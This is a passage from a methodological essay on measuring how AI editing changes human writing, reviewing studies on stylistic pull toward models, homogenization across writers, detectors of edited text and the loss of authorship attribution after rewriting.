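The sums run over all the drafts. The chance variations in h and h₂ are unrelated, so their product averages zero. In the example, if her other texts give a value of 5, the top line becomes 2 × 5 − 2 × 5 = 0, the correct result. Replacing h with h₂ everywhere would not work as well, because the chance variations in h₂ would then enter both factors. The other texts should be of the same kind as the draft, because her text messages are a poor guide to how she writes essays.

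Baumler and colleagues had this kind of material because their participants also wrote without assistance. When there is only one draft per person, a researcher can measure everyone's movement along a single line from the average writer to the model, as in the earlier four-writer example. Averaging across writers removes most of the chance error from that line, but the result describes the group, not how each writer moved from their own style toward the model's.

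### Generation and editing leave different traces

Shan and colleagues made the largest attempt to test whether edited text resembles generated text at all. Their first collection contained 45,000 texts, of which 5,000 were human writing from five sources: scientific abstracts, Wikipedia, WikiHow guides, Reddit answers and short stories. Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote the rest from matching prompts. For the second collection, three of the models edited 980 human texts in response to many different requests, from fixing the grammar to adding humour, and produced 273,420 edited versions.

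Their 14 features cover vocabulary, spelling, sentence structure and readability. Generated texts had higher entropy and lexical diversity than human ones. The classifier distinguished the two with 92% accuracy overall, and between 79% (GPT-OSS 120B) and 99% (Qwen 7B) depending on the model.

Editing raised lexical diversity slightly (d = +0.24) but lowered entropy (d = −0.28). Generated text was higher on both, so edited text moved toward it in diversity but away from it in entropy. By far the largest reported effect was a fall in lexical density, the share of words that carry content (d = −3.10), but this feature had mattered little for recognizing generated text.

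Shan and colleagues calculated these effect sizes as paired d, the average change from original to edited version divided by the standard deviation of those changes. The common convention that a d of 0.8 is large comes from comparing separate groups. A large paired d shows that a change is consistent, but the change itself may be small. Suppose human texts vary in lexical density with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and editing lowers nearly every text by about 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The paired d is −3.3, although the texts have moved only a fifth of the standard deviation among human texts. Measuring pull requires dividing the average change by that human standard deviation instead.

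A more serious problem is that the figure for lexical density (−3.10) conflicts with an appendix to the study. The appendix breaks the effects down by type of request, and lexical density rises in seven of the eight types and barely changes in the eighth, grammar correction (−0.01). By source of text, it rises in four of five. An overall average cannot fall steeply if none of its parts do, whichever version of d the appendix uses. Either the overall figure or the breakdown must be wrong, so it would be unwise to rely on the −3.10.

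The breakdown also suggests that text length explains part of the entropy result. When people ask for concision, the texts get shorter (−0.70), lexical diversity rises (+0.80) and entropy falls (−0.61). When they ask for more detail, the texts get somewhat longer (+0.19) and entropy rises (+0.47). As noted earlier, shortening a text is enough to raise lexical diversity and lower entropy. Most types of request shortened the texts, so some of the contrast between editing and generation may come from length. The result also depends on the editor, since GPT-OSS kept the word count roughly constant and its edits raised entropy (+0.44).

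### What the classifiers detect

Shan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same features to recognize edited text. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.98 for edited against generated text but only 0.80 for human against edited text. A classifier choosing among all three labels misclassified 32% of edited texts as human and only 6% as generated.

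The edited texts behind the two AUC figures came from only 20 originals. For edited versions of the other 980 originals, the classifier recognized 92 to 94% as edited rather than generated, even where the assistant had changed more than four-fifths of the text. On these features, heavy editing does not make a human draft resemble a generated text.

A good AUC doesn't show how far edited text has moved toward the model's style, however, because a text could move halfway and still be easy to distinguish from both human and generated writing. The study's closest measure of this movement is a classifier trained only on human and generated text, which scores every text along a single line between the two. It labelled 8.5% of the most lightly edited texts as AI writing, and 32% of those in which the assistant had changed 60 to 80% of the text. Heavier editing therefore seems to move texts somewhat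 toward the model's style, although the classifier still labelled about two-thirds of these heavily edited texts as human.

Shan and colleagues compared their classifiers with a detector built for edited text. To build it, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025, *EditLens*) had three models edit human texts with instructions from a set of 303. They measured how far each edit moved the text in an embedding, then trained a language model to predict that distance from the edited version alone. The score runs from 0 to 1. To check the distances, three people with long exposure to AI writing judged which text in each of 100 edited pairs had more AI editing. Their judgments agreed moderately to well with the distances, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

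EditLens distinguishes edited text from human text much better than the 14 features do, with an AUC of 0.97. At a false positive rate of 5%, EditLens catches 91% of edited texts, while the 14 features catch 34%. The features are better at distinguishing edited text from generated text, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.85 for EditLens.

Part of the reason is probably that EditLens works from the words themselves. In the edited texts, "notably" was 27 times as frequent as in human writing and "consequently" 21 times, while "hence" fell to about a sixth of its human rate. None of the 14 features counts particular words, so a researcher who relies on such summary measures could conclude that editing leaves a text's style nearly intact, even as the same few adverbs spread through different writers' prose.

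An EditLens score estimates how much AI editing a text has had, without needing the draft or samples of the model's writing, but it doesn't measure movement toward any one model's default style. Thai and colleagues found that a single AI edit raised the score of human texts by 0.38 on average but changed the score of AI-generated texts by −0.05, as one would expect if a text already in a model's style has little further to go. However, they trained EditLens to predict a text's distance from the original in any direction, using an embedding that captures meaning more than style. When they tested nine of the preset requests in the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" scored lowest, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed", which change a text's content as well as its style, scored highest.

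### The essay-revision experiment

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares AI edits of essay drafts with the writers' own revisions of the same drafts. The drafts come from a collection that Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022) describe in *ArgRewrite V.2*. Eighty-six people, mostly students at two universities in Pittsburgh, read the same article about self-driving cars and wrote a newspaper opinion piece for or against them. A few days later, each received an expert's comments and revised the draft. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, the essays date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the revisions show how people edit without an AI assistant.

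In the experiment, three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) revised the same drafts using the same comments, under five different instructions. A map of the embeddings of all the versions showed each revision as an arrow from the original draft. The arrows for the writers' own revisions were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer, pointed in the same direction for all three models, and ended in a region with no human essays.

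To measure changes in wording, the experiment used the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of draft and revision:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p · log(p / a) + ½ Σ q · log(q / a)

Here p and q are a word's shares of the two texts, and a is the average of p and q. The result is 0 if both texts use every word equally often, and it is highest if they have no words in common. The writers' revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3. For general revision, Claude averaged 0.476, the lowest of the three models. GPT-5 mini averaged nearly three times the human level, with many essays above 0.7.

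The models also changed the essays' grammar. In general revisions, they cut pronouns by roughly 40 to 60% and determiners (words like "the" and "this") by 25 to 50%, and used 57 to 90% more adjectives. The writers' own revisions changed most word classes by less than 5%. One writer wrote that self-driving cars might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. Gemini, asked to expand the essay, dropped the film and wrote about turning "futuristic fiction into a tangible reality".

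The paper stresses that models made large changes even when asked for minimal edits. Its appendix weakens this claim, because the "minimal" instruction told the models to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so a model that rewrote everything was following the instruction. The instruction to revise for grammar is a fairer test of whether models limit their edits. Without the expert's comments, it moved essays by 0.04 to 0.05 in the embedding, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for "minimal" rewriting. Adding the comments roughly tripled the effect of grammar edits in a second embedding, which is unsurprising because the comments also invited changes beyond grammar, such as to the order of ideas. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the effects of asking for a revision or a rewrite, but much weaker evidence about proofreading.

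### Whether the two studies conflict

Shan and colleagues found edited text close to human writing, while the essay experiment found it in a separate region. The studies used different models and requests, and they also measured different things. The embedding in the essay experiment mainly represents meaning, so edits could shift essays in the same direction because the models added similar arguments. The 14 features Shan and colleagues used capture almost nothing about meaning. They also miss much of what the essay experiment found in the wording, since none of them counts pronouns or particular words.

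The studies may agree where they overlap. Using more nouns and adjectives and fewer pronouns and determiners should raise lexical density, the share of words that are content words. That fits the appendix of the study by Shan and colleagues, where lexical density mostly rises, but contradicts their headline figure.

Edits that move essays in a common direction also don't necessarily move them toward the model's style. The essay experiment has no m, because it did not have the models write their own opinion pieces from the original instructions. Its arrows could be parallel and still pass well to one side of the model's default style, as with the second assistant in the example above. The map may also exaggerate how parallel the arrows are, because it keeps only the two dimensions along which the essays differ most, out of several hundred. The average cosine between the arrows in the full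 embedding would be a better test of how parallel they are.

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, found separate evidence that the common direction extends to style. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives and measured 13 markers of style and voice. All three models made the narratives more polished, with less trace of the writer's situation, whether they were asked to "improve" the text or merely to "rewrite" it. Asking them to preserve the writer's voice made the changes 32% smaller but left their direction the same. These models are newer than those in the essay experiment, so the tendency has not disappeared as models have improved.

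The most plausible reading is that assistants change style in a consistent direction of their own, which only partly matches how they write from scratch. A researcher could test this directly with the 86 essays by having the models write the same opinion piece from the original instructions, averaging the results to get m, and calculating the share for every edited essay. The collection has three drafts of one essay per person but no independent samples of each person's writing, so the calculation would have to use the line from the average writer to the model.

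### Human revision as the baseline

If a measure compares an edited text only with its draft, it counts every effect of revision as the assistant's. People also make their writing more formal when they revise it, and the model's default style is formal, so a writer's own second draft may move toward that style without any AI. The assistant's effect is the difference between its version and the one the writer would otherwise have produced.

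In the earlier example, the draft scored −1 on nominalizations and 1 on contractions, and the model scored 3 and −2. Suppose the writer's own revision would have raised nominalizations by 0.8 standard deviations and lowered contractions by 0.6. The share for that revision is (0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3) / 25 = 0.20. The first assistant's share was 0.32, so only 0.12 of it goes beyond ordinary revision. Subtracting the writer's share also removes some of the inflation due to chance, but not all of it, because writers usually keep more of a draft's accidental word choices than an assistant does.

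Kashefi and colleagues found that writers in the Pittsburgh collection made an average of 19 sentence-level revisions per essay between the first and second drafts, and that about 60% of these changed the content. The essays grew from 516 to 568 words on average. Yet the proportions of the word classes stayed almost unchanged. People can rework an argument and still sound like themselves, so the amount of revision does not explain the models' effect on pronouns.

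*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the same 86 essays to test a detector that estimates AI editing word by word. The average score was 0.011 for both the first drafts and the writers' revisions, and 0.594 for the AI-edited versions. Every AI-edited essay scored higher than both human versions of it. The developers trained the detector to give human writing a score of zero, so the low scores for human revisions show that it works, not that the writers' styles stayed the same. But the result makes it hard to argue that the detector merely responds to any revision.

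Bao and colleagues also distinguish the share of words an assistant edited from how much it changed each one. As people requested more polishing, the share of edited words rose steadily while the change per word stayed fairly stable. An assistant asked to edit lightly therefore seems to make the same kind of edit in fewer places. If that holds for style, the share of the distance a text moves toward the model's style should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of text edited, and a writer could limit the shift by restricting which passages the assistant may edit.

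The right baseline depends on how the text would have been revised without the AI. Students who revise their own work after an expert's comments are a good comparison for students who give those comments to ChatGPT. For an office worker who would otherwise have sent an email unrevised, the first draft is the better baseline. For a novelist with an editor, the baseline is the professionally edited manuscript, which may also have moved away from her own style.

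Texts can move far toward a model's style and still differ from one another. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) tests whether such differences survive, using programs that estimate, for example, how angry or distressed the writer of a message was. The estimates get worse after a model polishes the messages, and the study then retrains the programs on polished text. Any accuracy that returns had been lost to a shift that a reader could learn to allow for, and the rest was lost because the differences between messages had disappeared. When Llama-3.1-8B did the polishing, retraining recovered none of the lost accuracy for distress or emotional intensity.

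## Measuring whether writers become more alike

Researchers can calculate the pull on a single draft, but they need texts by many writers to measure spread, which is how much the writers differ from one another. They calculate spread separately for texts with and without an assistant's edits.

### Three measures of spread

The simplest measure is the variance of one feature, which averages the writers' squared distances from their mean. Suppose five writers use "but" 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 times per thousand words. Their squared distances from the mean of 5 add up to 40. The usual formula divides this by 4, one less than the number of writers, to give a variance of 10. If an assistant moves everyone halfway to the mean, the rates become 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the variance falls to 2.5.

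The average distance between pairs of writers can combine many features, for example with Burrows's Delta. For "but" alone, the average difference across the ten pairs falls from 4 to 2. The assistant reduces the variance by 75% but the average distance by only 50%, because variance squares the differences. Percentages from studies that use different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

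A thousand writers form 499,500 pairs, but each writer appears in 999 of them, so the pairs are not independent. To find the margin of error, the researcher should use the bootstrap, which means drawing writers at random with replacement, recalculating the average distance, and repeating this thousands of times.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the essay-revision experiment used to compare a draft with its revision, can also compare the word frequencies of many writers:

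JSD = H(pooled frequencies) − average of H(each writer's frequencies)

H is entropy, and the pooled frequencies are the average of the individual writers' frequencies. Suppose Anna uses "but" for 90% of her contrasts and "however" for the other 10%, while Ben does the reverse. Their pooled frequencies are 50% for each word, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Each writer's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. It would be 0 if they both used the two words at the same rates.

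This divergence captures differences in particular words that a summary such as the type-token ratio misses. But it also captures differences in topic, and it is high for short texts because they share few words by chance. An assistant that lengthens everyone's emails could therefore lower the divergence without changing anyone's habits. Measuring only function words and comparing texts of equal length reduces both problems.

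*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) treats vocabulary, syntax and meaning as separate kinds of diversity. It makes sense to measure the spread among writers separately for each kind too, because an assistant could make people's vocabularies more alike without changing how much their sentence structures differ.

### What Levene's test does

A fall in variance may be due to chance. Levene's test, which Howard Levene proposed in 1960, calculates how far each observation lies from the middle of its group, ignoring direction, and tests whether the average distance differs between groups. *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory* (Gastwirth, Gel and Miao, 2010) explains that an earlier test of variances was unreliable when the data didn't follow a bell curve. Levene measured distances from the group's mean,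 but later versions use the median, which makes the test more robust.

In the example with five writers, the average distance from the median falls from 2.4 to 1.2. The test divides the variation between the two groups' average distances by the variation within the groups, and the resulting statistic, F, is 2.06. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 19% of the time. Five writers are too few to rule out chance, even though the variance has fallen by 75%. With 50 writers in the same pattern, F would be about 25, a value that chance alone would very rarely produce.

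Gastwirth and colleagues stress that observations should be independent within and between groups. An original text and its edited version are not independent. If unusual texts tend to stay unusual after editing, the ordinary test overstates the uncertainty and can miss a real change. A bootstrap that keeps the two versions of each text together avoids this problem.

### Why the writer should be the unit of analysis

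Suppose each of the five writers supplied ten emails, using "but" at the same rate in all ten, and the researcher entered all 50 emails in the test. F would again be about 25, but the study would still include only five people. Ten emails from one person provide a lot of information about that person but almost none about how much people in general differ.

Counting texts instead of writers can also make writers seem to have become more alike when they haven't. The variance across all emails is the variance between writers plus the variance among each writer's own emails. Suppose these are 4 and 5, for a total of 9. An assistant that makes each person more consistent across emails might reduce the 5 to 2. The total falls by a third, but the writers differ from one another as much as before and are now easier to tell apart.

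A researcher needs several texts per person to separate differences between writers from variation among each writer's own texts. The spread between writers is the variance of their averages, minus the part that comes from that within-writer variation.

### Rewriting texts from before ChatGPT

The largest published test of spread under controlled rewriting is by Sourati and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, all written before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro each rewrote every text twice, once when asked simply to rephrase it and once when asked to use the best syntax and grammar and make any other necessary revisions. Sourati and colleagues then scored each text for writing complexity and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

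The table gives the variance after rewriting and the percentage change. An asterisk marks the two changes that were not significant in Levene's test.

| Model and request | arXiv abstracts (0.0090 before) | Reddit stories (0.0091 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | 0.0071 (−21%) | 0.0076 (−16%)* |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | 0.0074 (−18%) | 0.0069 (−24%) |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | 0.0070 (−22%) | 0.0063 (−31%) |
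| GPT-3.5, grammar | 0.0071 (−21%) | 0.0068 (−25%) |
| Llama 3, rephrase | 0.0064 (−29%) | 0.0045 (−51%) |
| Llama 3, grammar | 0.0111 (+23%)* | 0.0069 (−24%) |

The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reports a reduction in variance of 21–50%. Nine of the twelve results fall in this range. The other three are Gemini's two smallest reductions, one of which was significant, and an increase. The 50% figure comes from a single combination, and the next largest reduction is 31%. The median, a 23% reduction, describes the experiment better than the range does.

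The rise deserves attention despite its asterisk. Its p-value on Levene's test was 0.066, just above the usual threshold, so it could be due to chance. But it is about as large as the typical fall, and the same model also produced the largest fall when given a different request and a different kind of text.

Eight of the ten significant falls in variance have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and only Llama's two rephrasing results would remain significant after a strict correction for running twelve tests. But variance fell in 11 of 12 cases, and a test that ignores pairing tends to miss real changes. The experiment is good evidence that these models usually reduced the variance of this score, but weaker evidence about any one model or request.

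The unit of analysis was the document. A Reddit user can post many stories, and arXiv papers often have several authors. Few people are likely to appear repeatedly in a random sample of 1,000, so repeat authors probably didn't distort the p-values much. But the experiment can't separate differences between writers from variation within each writer's work.

In an appendix, Sourati and colleagues repeated the test on four collections in which each text represents one person: student essays, Facebook posts, speeches in the US Congress, and reactions to news articles. Variance fell in 19 of 24 combinations, including all six for the speeches, where it fell by 23 to 58%. GPT-3.5 barely changed the variance of the student essays. None of the results for the news reactions was significant, not even a fall of 35%, but that collection had only 57 writers.

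The appendix reports results for ten more requests with GPT-3.5, and some of them show why a p-value from Levene's test isn't enough. When GPT-3.5 improved the fluency of arXiv abstracts, the variance stayed at 0.0090, yet the test found a significant difference (p = 0.009). Most abstracts may have moved closer together while a few became outliers. If ten texts each lie 1 unit from the median, and nine move to 0.5 while one moves out to 2.8, the average distance falls by 27% but the variance hardly changes.

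F also doesn't show whether the spread grew or shrank. When GPT-3.5 made the Facebook posts more readable, their variance rose from 0.0092 to 0.0103 (p = 0.001). The appendix presents the results for these collections as the same homogenization pattern, but a significant difference alone doesn't establish that the texts became more alike. The average distances from the median would show whether most of the posts had moved closer together or further apart.

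### What the complexity score measures

The score averages five features. One is Simpson's index, the probability that two words picked at random from a text are the same. The others are entropy, the type-token ratio, the number of words that occur only once, and the average distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence.

Four of these five measure how varied the vocabulary is, so they largely repeat one another, and sentence structure counts for only a fifth of the score. Simpson's index rises with repetition while the other vocabulary measures rise with variety, so it partly cancels them out unless the researcher reverses it first. Equally varied texts may also share few words. A fall in the variance of this score means that the texts have become more similar in complexity, which is narrower than similarity in style.

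Text length is a more serious problem because it affects most of the vocabulary measures. Suppose all writers use 143 different words in a 250-word text, 232 in a 500-word text and 378 in a 1,000-word text. A 250-word story then has a type-token ratio of 0.57, and a 1,000-word story has a ratio of 0.38. If an assistant halves the long story and keeps the short one the same length, the difference between the ratios falls from 0.19 to 0.11, although nobody's vocabulary habits have changed. Some of the measured homogenization could therefore come from text lengths becoming more similar. Scoring equal-length samples from the originals and the rewrites would test this.

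Averaging the features before calculating the variance can also make the variance fall when no single feature varies less. If two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their average has a variance of 0.95. If rewriting lowers the correlation to 0.3, the variance of the average falls by 32%, to 0.65, although each feature still has a variance of 1. Separate results for each feature would show whether this happened.

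Ordinary correction may also account for part of the fall. A misspelled word counts as a different word from its correct form, so fixing spelling reduces the apparent vocabulary of careless writers but not that of careful ones. *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (Wang and Spitz, 2024) tested four traditional writing tools alongside four language models. Adding a conventional grammar checker to the experiment by Sourati and colleagues would help separate the effect of correction from that of a model's stylistic preferences.

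All three models were also out of date by the time the study appeared. Van Nuenen found that newer models still change style in a common direction, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the spread. Current assistants could homogenize writing more or less than these three did.

### From a fall in variance to a share of the distance

A simple model translates a fall in variance into an amount of movement. Let x be the score of an original text and m a point toward which the assistant moves every text. If it always covers the same share λ of the distance, the edited score is:

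e = x + λ(m − x) = (1 − λ)x + λm

The term λm is the same for every text, so it changes the average but not the differences. Every text's deviation from the average shrinks by the factor 1 − λ. Variance uses squared deviations, so:

variance after = (1 − λ)² · variance before

A 21% fall in variance leaves 0.79 of it. The square root of 0.79 is 0.89, so λ is about 0.11. For a 50% fall, λ is about 0.29. On this model, the assistants moved the texts about 11 to 29% of the way to a common point, and the average distance between pairs fell by the same percentage. Because m drops out of the formula for the variance, the result can't show whether the common point is the assistants' default style or the writers' own average.

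The assumption that every text moves by the same share is doubtful. An assistant may rewrite one story completely and barely touch another. If the shares differ but are unrelated to the original scores, the formula becomes:

variance after = average of (1 − λ)² · variance before + variance of λ · D²

D is the distance from the writers' average to m. Suppose the original variance is 1, D is 3, and the assistant moves half the texts halfway to m and leaves the rest unchanged. The first term is 0.625 and the second is 0.5625, so the variance rises to 1.19. It rises even though half the texts moved toward the model, because the edited and unedited texts now have different averages. The same can happen in a company where only half the staff use an assistant. It might also explain Llama's result on the arXiv abstracts, since the grammar request did not specify how much to revise.

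Other departures from the assumption can make λ too high or too low. A model's random word choices add variance, which hides some of the convergence. An assistant that removes the chance variation in short texts can lower the variance without making the writers' habits more alike. If the assistant has more than one target, such as one style for horror stories and another for comic stories, writers within each genre may converge strongly while the variance across all the stories barely falls.

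### When the choice of measure reverses the result

In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) report what seems to be the opposite of homogenization. They had 18 models write emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat messages for 112 tasks, with up to ten attempts at each. In all four kinds of writing, every model scored higher on MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, than the average for human texts from before ChatGPT.

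Some of this gap may come from the comparison texts, which included tweets and brief chat messages and were not responses to the same tasks. Email is the fairest comparison because the lengths were similar. The models scored between 107 and 150 on email, while emails by Enron employees averaged 101.5.

Roongta and colleagues contrast this result with the narrowing that Sourati and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. MTLD measures variety within a text, while the rewriting experiment measured how much a score varied between texts. If an assistant makes Anna and Ben from the earlier example each use "but" and "however" equally often, the entropy of each writer's choices rises from 0.47 to 1 bit, and the divergence between them falls from 0.53 to 0.

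The SlopBench outputs look diverse or repetitive depending on the measure. Mistral Large was about average among the models in lexical diversity, but its score for repeated openings implies that, in a typical task, about 92% of its attempts began with the same five words. Ignoring greetings such as "Hi Carol" barely changed the score. A researcher who measured only lexical diversity would miss this repetition, which people see when many of them ask the same model for the same kind of email. But the models generated these texts from identical instructions, so the results don't show how much editing by a model would homogenize people's own drafts.

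## Testing whether a writer can still be recognized after AI editing

Researchers can directly measure how recognizable writers remain by training an attribution method on people's own writing and testing it on texts that an assistant has edited. Measuring the fall in spread alone isn't enough, because how easily writers can be told apart also depends on how consistent each writer is.

### The Idiolect Erasure Rate

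The test needs several writers and many texts by each that no assistant has touched. The researcher trains an attribution model on most of these texts and keeps the rest aside. The model then names the author of each text kept aside, first in its original form and again after an assistant has edited it. Malik and Awan, whose study appeared in August 2026, call the drop in accuracy the Idiolect Erasure Rate, or IER:

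IER = accuracy on originals − accuracy on edited versions

If the model correctly identifies 80% of the authors before editing and 30% afterwards, the IER is 50 percentage points. Because the test uses the same texts before and after editing, differences in subject can't explain the drop.

Malik and Awan tested 200 posts by 50 bloggers, 80 emails by 20 Enron employees and 100 news articles by 25 Reuters journalists, all written before modern generative AI. The texts averaged 190 words. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrote each one for clarity and professionalism. They used two attribution models, one based on short strings of characters and words and the other on the style embedding LUAR.

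| Texts | Attribution model | Originals | After heavy rewriting | IER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | Strings | 81.0% | 42.5% | 38.5 |
| Blogs | LUAR | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 |
| Email | Strings | 93.8% | 65.1% | 28.7 |
| Email | LUAR | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 |
| News | Strings | 91.0% | 81.0% | 10.0 |
| News | LUAR | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 |

The IER depends on the starting accuracy, because accuracy rarely falls below the level of guessing. Guessing would name the right blogger 2% of the time and the right Enron employee 5% of the time. LUAR lost 84% of its advantage over guessing on blogs and 79% on email, so the two results are closer than the drops of 66.5 and 52.5 points make them look. The 52.5-point drop on email is also less certain because it comes from only 20 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 31 to 71 points.

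LUAR could still identify the journalists by their regular subjects, so the news result does not show that they kept their styles. Topic probably also helps explain why the strings lost less accuracy than LUAR on blogs, although both started at about 81%. An assistant that rewrites a post about someone's allotment will usually keep the words "allotment" and "tomatoes", and a model that counts words can still use them to identify the writer.

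Malik and Awan chose LUAR partly because of a test in which they shuffled the words of each text. LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%, while the accuracy of MiniLM, an embedding that mainly captures meaning, fell only from 38.5% to 36%. This shows that LUAR uses more than a text's vocabulary, but shuffling is a doubtful test of sensitivity to style. It doesn't change how often function words such as "upon" occur, so a method based on those words would keep all its accuracy and appear to ignore style. LUAR's accuracy might also have fallen because shuffled text is unlike anything in its training data.

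### Lighter edits and other assistants

When the assistant corrected only grammar and spelling, accuracy using the strings fell by 5 points on blogs and 3.7 on email. The email drop is three messages out of 80, which could be chance. A conventional grammar corrector reduced LUAR's accuracy on blogs by 15 points, compared with 66.5 for heavy rewriting. Writers' mistakes evidently help identify them, but most of the loss comes from rewriting sentences that had nothing wrong with them.

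Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice reduced the loss for the strings, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the writers. Adding "keep my voice" to a request therefore may not work. However, Malik and Awan's main assistant was a very small model, which may follow the instruction poorly. They give exact figures for commercial assistants only for heavy rewriting. GPT-4o-mini reduced LUAR's accuracy by 58.5 points on blogs and 53.8 on email, and Gemini Flash reduced it by 60.5 and 52.5. The loss from heavy rewriting is therefore not limited to small models, but current assistants may preserve a voice better when asked.

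### Whether the style is lost or only shifted

An attribution model trained on original texts can fail on edited ones because the assistant has removed the differences between writers. It can also fail because the assistant has shifted everyone's texts equally, as in the earlier example with four writers.

Retraining, which the earlier study of polished messages used, can separate the two cases. The researcher has the assistant edit the training texts too, trains a new model on the edited versions, and tests it on the edited texts kept aside. Let A be the original model's accuracy on originals, B its accuracy on edited texts, and C the retrained model's accuracy on edited texts. The total fall then splits into two parts:

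A − B = (C − B) + (A − C)

The first part is the accuracy that retraining recovers. The remaining loss, A − C, is the better estimate of how much identifying information the editing removed, though a different attribution method might recover more. The subjects of the texts also mustn't identify the writers, or the retrained model could recover its accuracy from topic alone.

Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, ran this test on texts by 15 bloggers, using two older programs designed to hide authorship. DS-PAN simplifies sentences by fixed rules, and Mutant-X searches for word changes that mislead an attribution model. Attribution accuracy averaged 76.7% on the original texts and 47.5% on the altered ones. Training the attribution model on the same program's output raised the average to 71.1%, recovering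 about four-fifths of the loss.

Retraining restored almost all of the lost accuracy for Mutant-X, raising it from 44.3% to 75.7%, and less of it for DS-PAN, raising it from 50.7% to 68.6%. An AI assistant changes far more of a text than either program, so retraining might recover much less accuracy after AI editing. But the experiment shows that accuracy can drop sharply while most of the identifying information survives.

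Malik and Awan do not report a retraining test, so their IER could include both kinds of loss. The rewritten messages kept much the same meaning as the originals, so it is unlikely that the model failed because the content had changed. Attribution from function words also got substantially worse, which confirms that the assistant affected style. Neither result separates a common shift in style from a loss of differences between writers.

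The remaining check is more relevant. Malik and Awan found that the rewritten texts had become harder to tell apart, as they would if differences between them had really been lost. However, they don't report how much harder. If they compared the texts by cosine similarity, a shift shared by all the texts could have the same effect, as it did with Anna's and Ben's letters.

Their test with pooled messages is also open to both readings. With 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every writer once it had eight original posts by each. With rewritten posts, accuracy levelled off near 50%, however many it had. Malik and Awan conclude that collecting more messages does not recover the erased identity. But pooling averages out only chance variation between posts, not a shift that affects every post, so a model trained on originals would keep making the same mistakes. In the four-writer example, accuracy would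 also stay at 50% with any number of equally shifted texts.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Variance fell in the previous section's rewriting experiment, so some differences probably do disappear. But the fall was equivalent to moving texts only 11 to 29% of the way to a common point, which seems too little to explain why LUAR lost 84% of its advantage over guessing. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and features. Retraining on the blog posts would give a much better answer. It would require rewriting about 6,000 training posts, which is easily affordable with a small model.

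### Predicting personal traits

Writing also carries signals of the groups people belong to. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from their texts. They took age, gender and party from the records of 710 members of the US Congress, and personality, empathy and moral values from questionnaires completed by the writers of essays and Facebook posts. They then applied the same classifiers to versions of the texts rewritten by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 or Gemini Pro.

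The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's predictions for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over guessing disappeared.

| Trait | Originals | Rewritten | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
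| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Sourati and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 6 points but stayed above chance. The classifiers weren't very accurate to begin with, so these drops removed between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing for most traits, and nearly all of it for age.

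The statistical evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest. The tests treat repeated runs of the classifiers as separate observations, so the empathy comparison has more than 6,500 observations from essays by only 57 people. Sourati and colleagues also kept only the classifiers that beat chance on the originals. Some will have done so by luck, and their scores would tend to fall on other texts even if rewriting had no effect.

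After rewriting, the classifiers more often labelled writers as older, male, Democratic, less extraverted and more concerned with morality, and less often as empathetic. The shift was largest for party affiliation, where they mislabelled many Republicans as Democrats. Sourati and colleagues interpret this as evidence that rewriting pushes people's writing toward certain profiles.

A shift common to all the speeches would also produce errors that lean one way. Suppose a classifier gives Republican speeches an average score of −1 and Democratic speeches an average of 1, and labels everything above 0 as Democratic. If rewriting adds 1.5 to every score, the averages become 0.5 and 2.5, and the classifier labels most Republicans as Democrats. Yet the parties are as far apart as before, and moving the dividing line to 1.5 would restore the original accuracy. Retraining the classifier on rewritten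 speeches would show how much of the real loss in accuracy comes from such a shift.

The classifiers may partly recognize the period of a speech, because the speeches span the 43rd to the 114th Congress, or roughly the 1870s to the 2010s. A model that modernizes the wording could then change the predicted party without making the speech any more Democratic, so the predictions don't show that the models write like elderly Democrats.

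### Which links between words and traits survive

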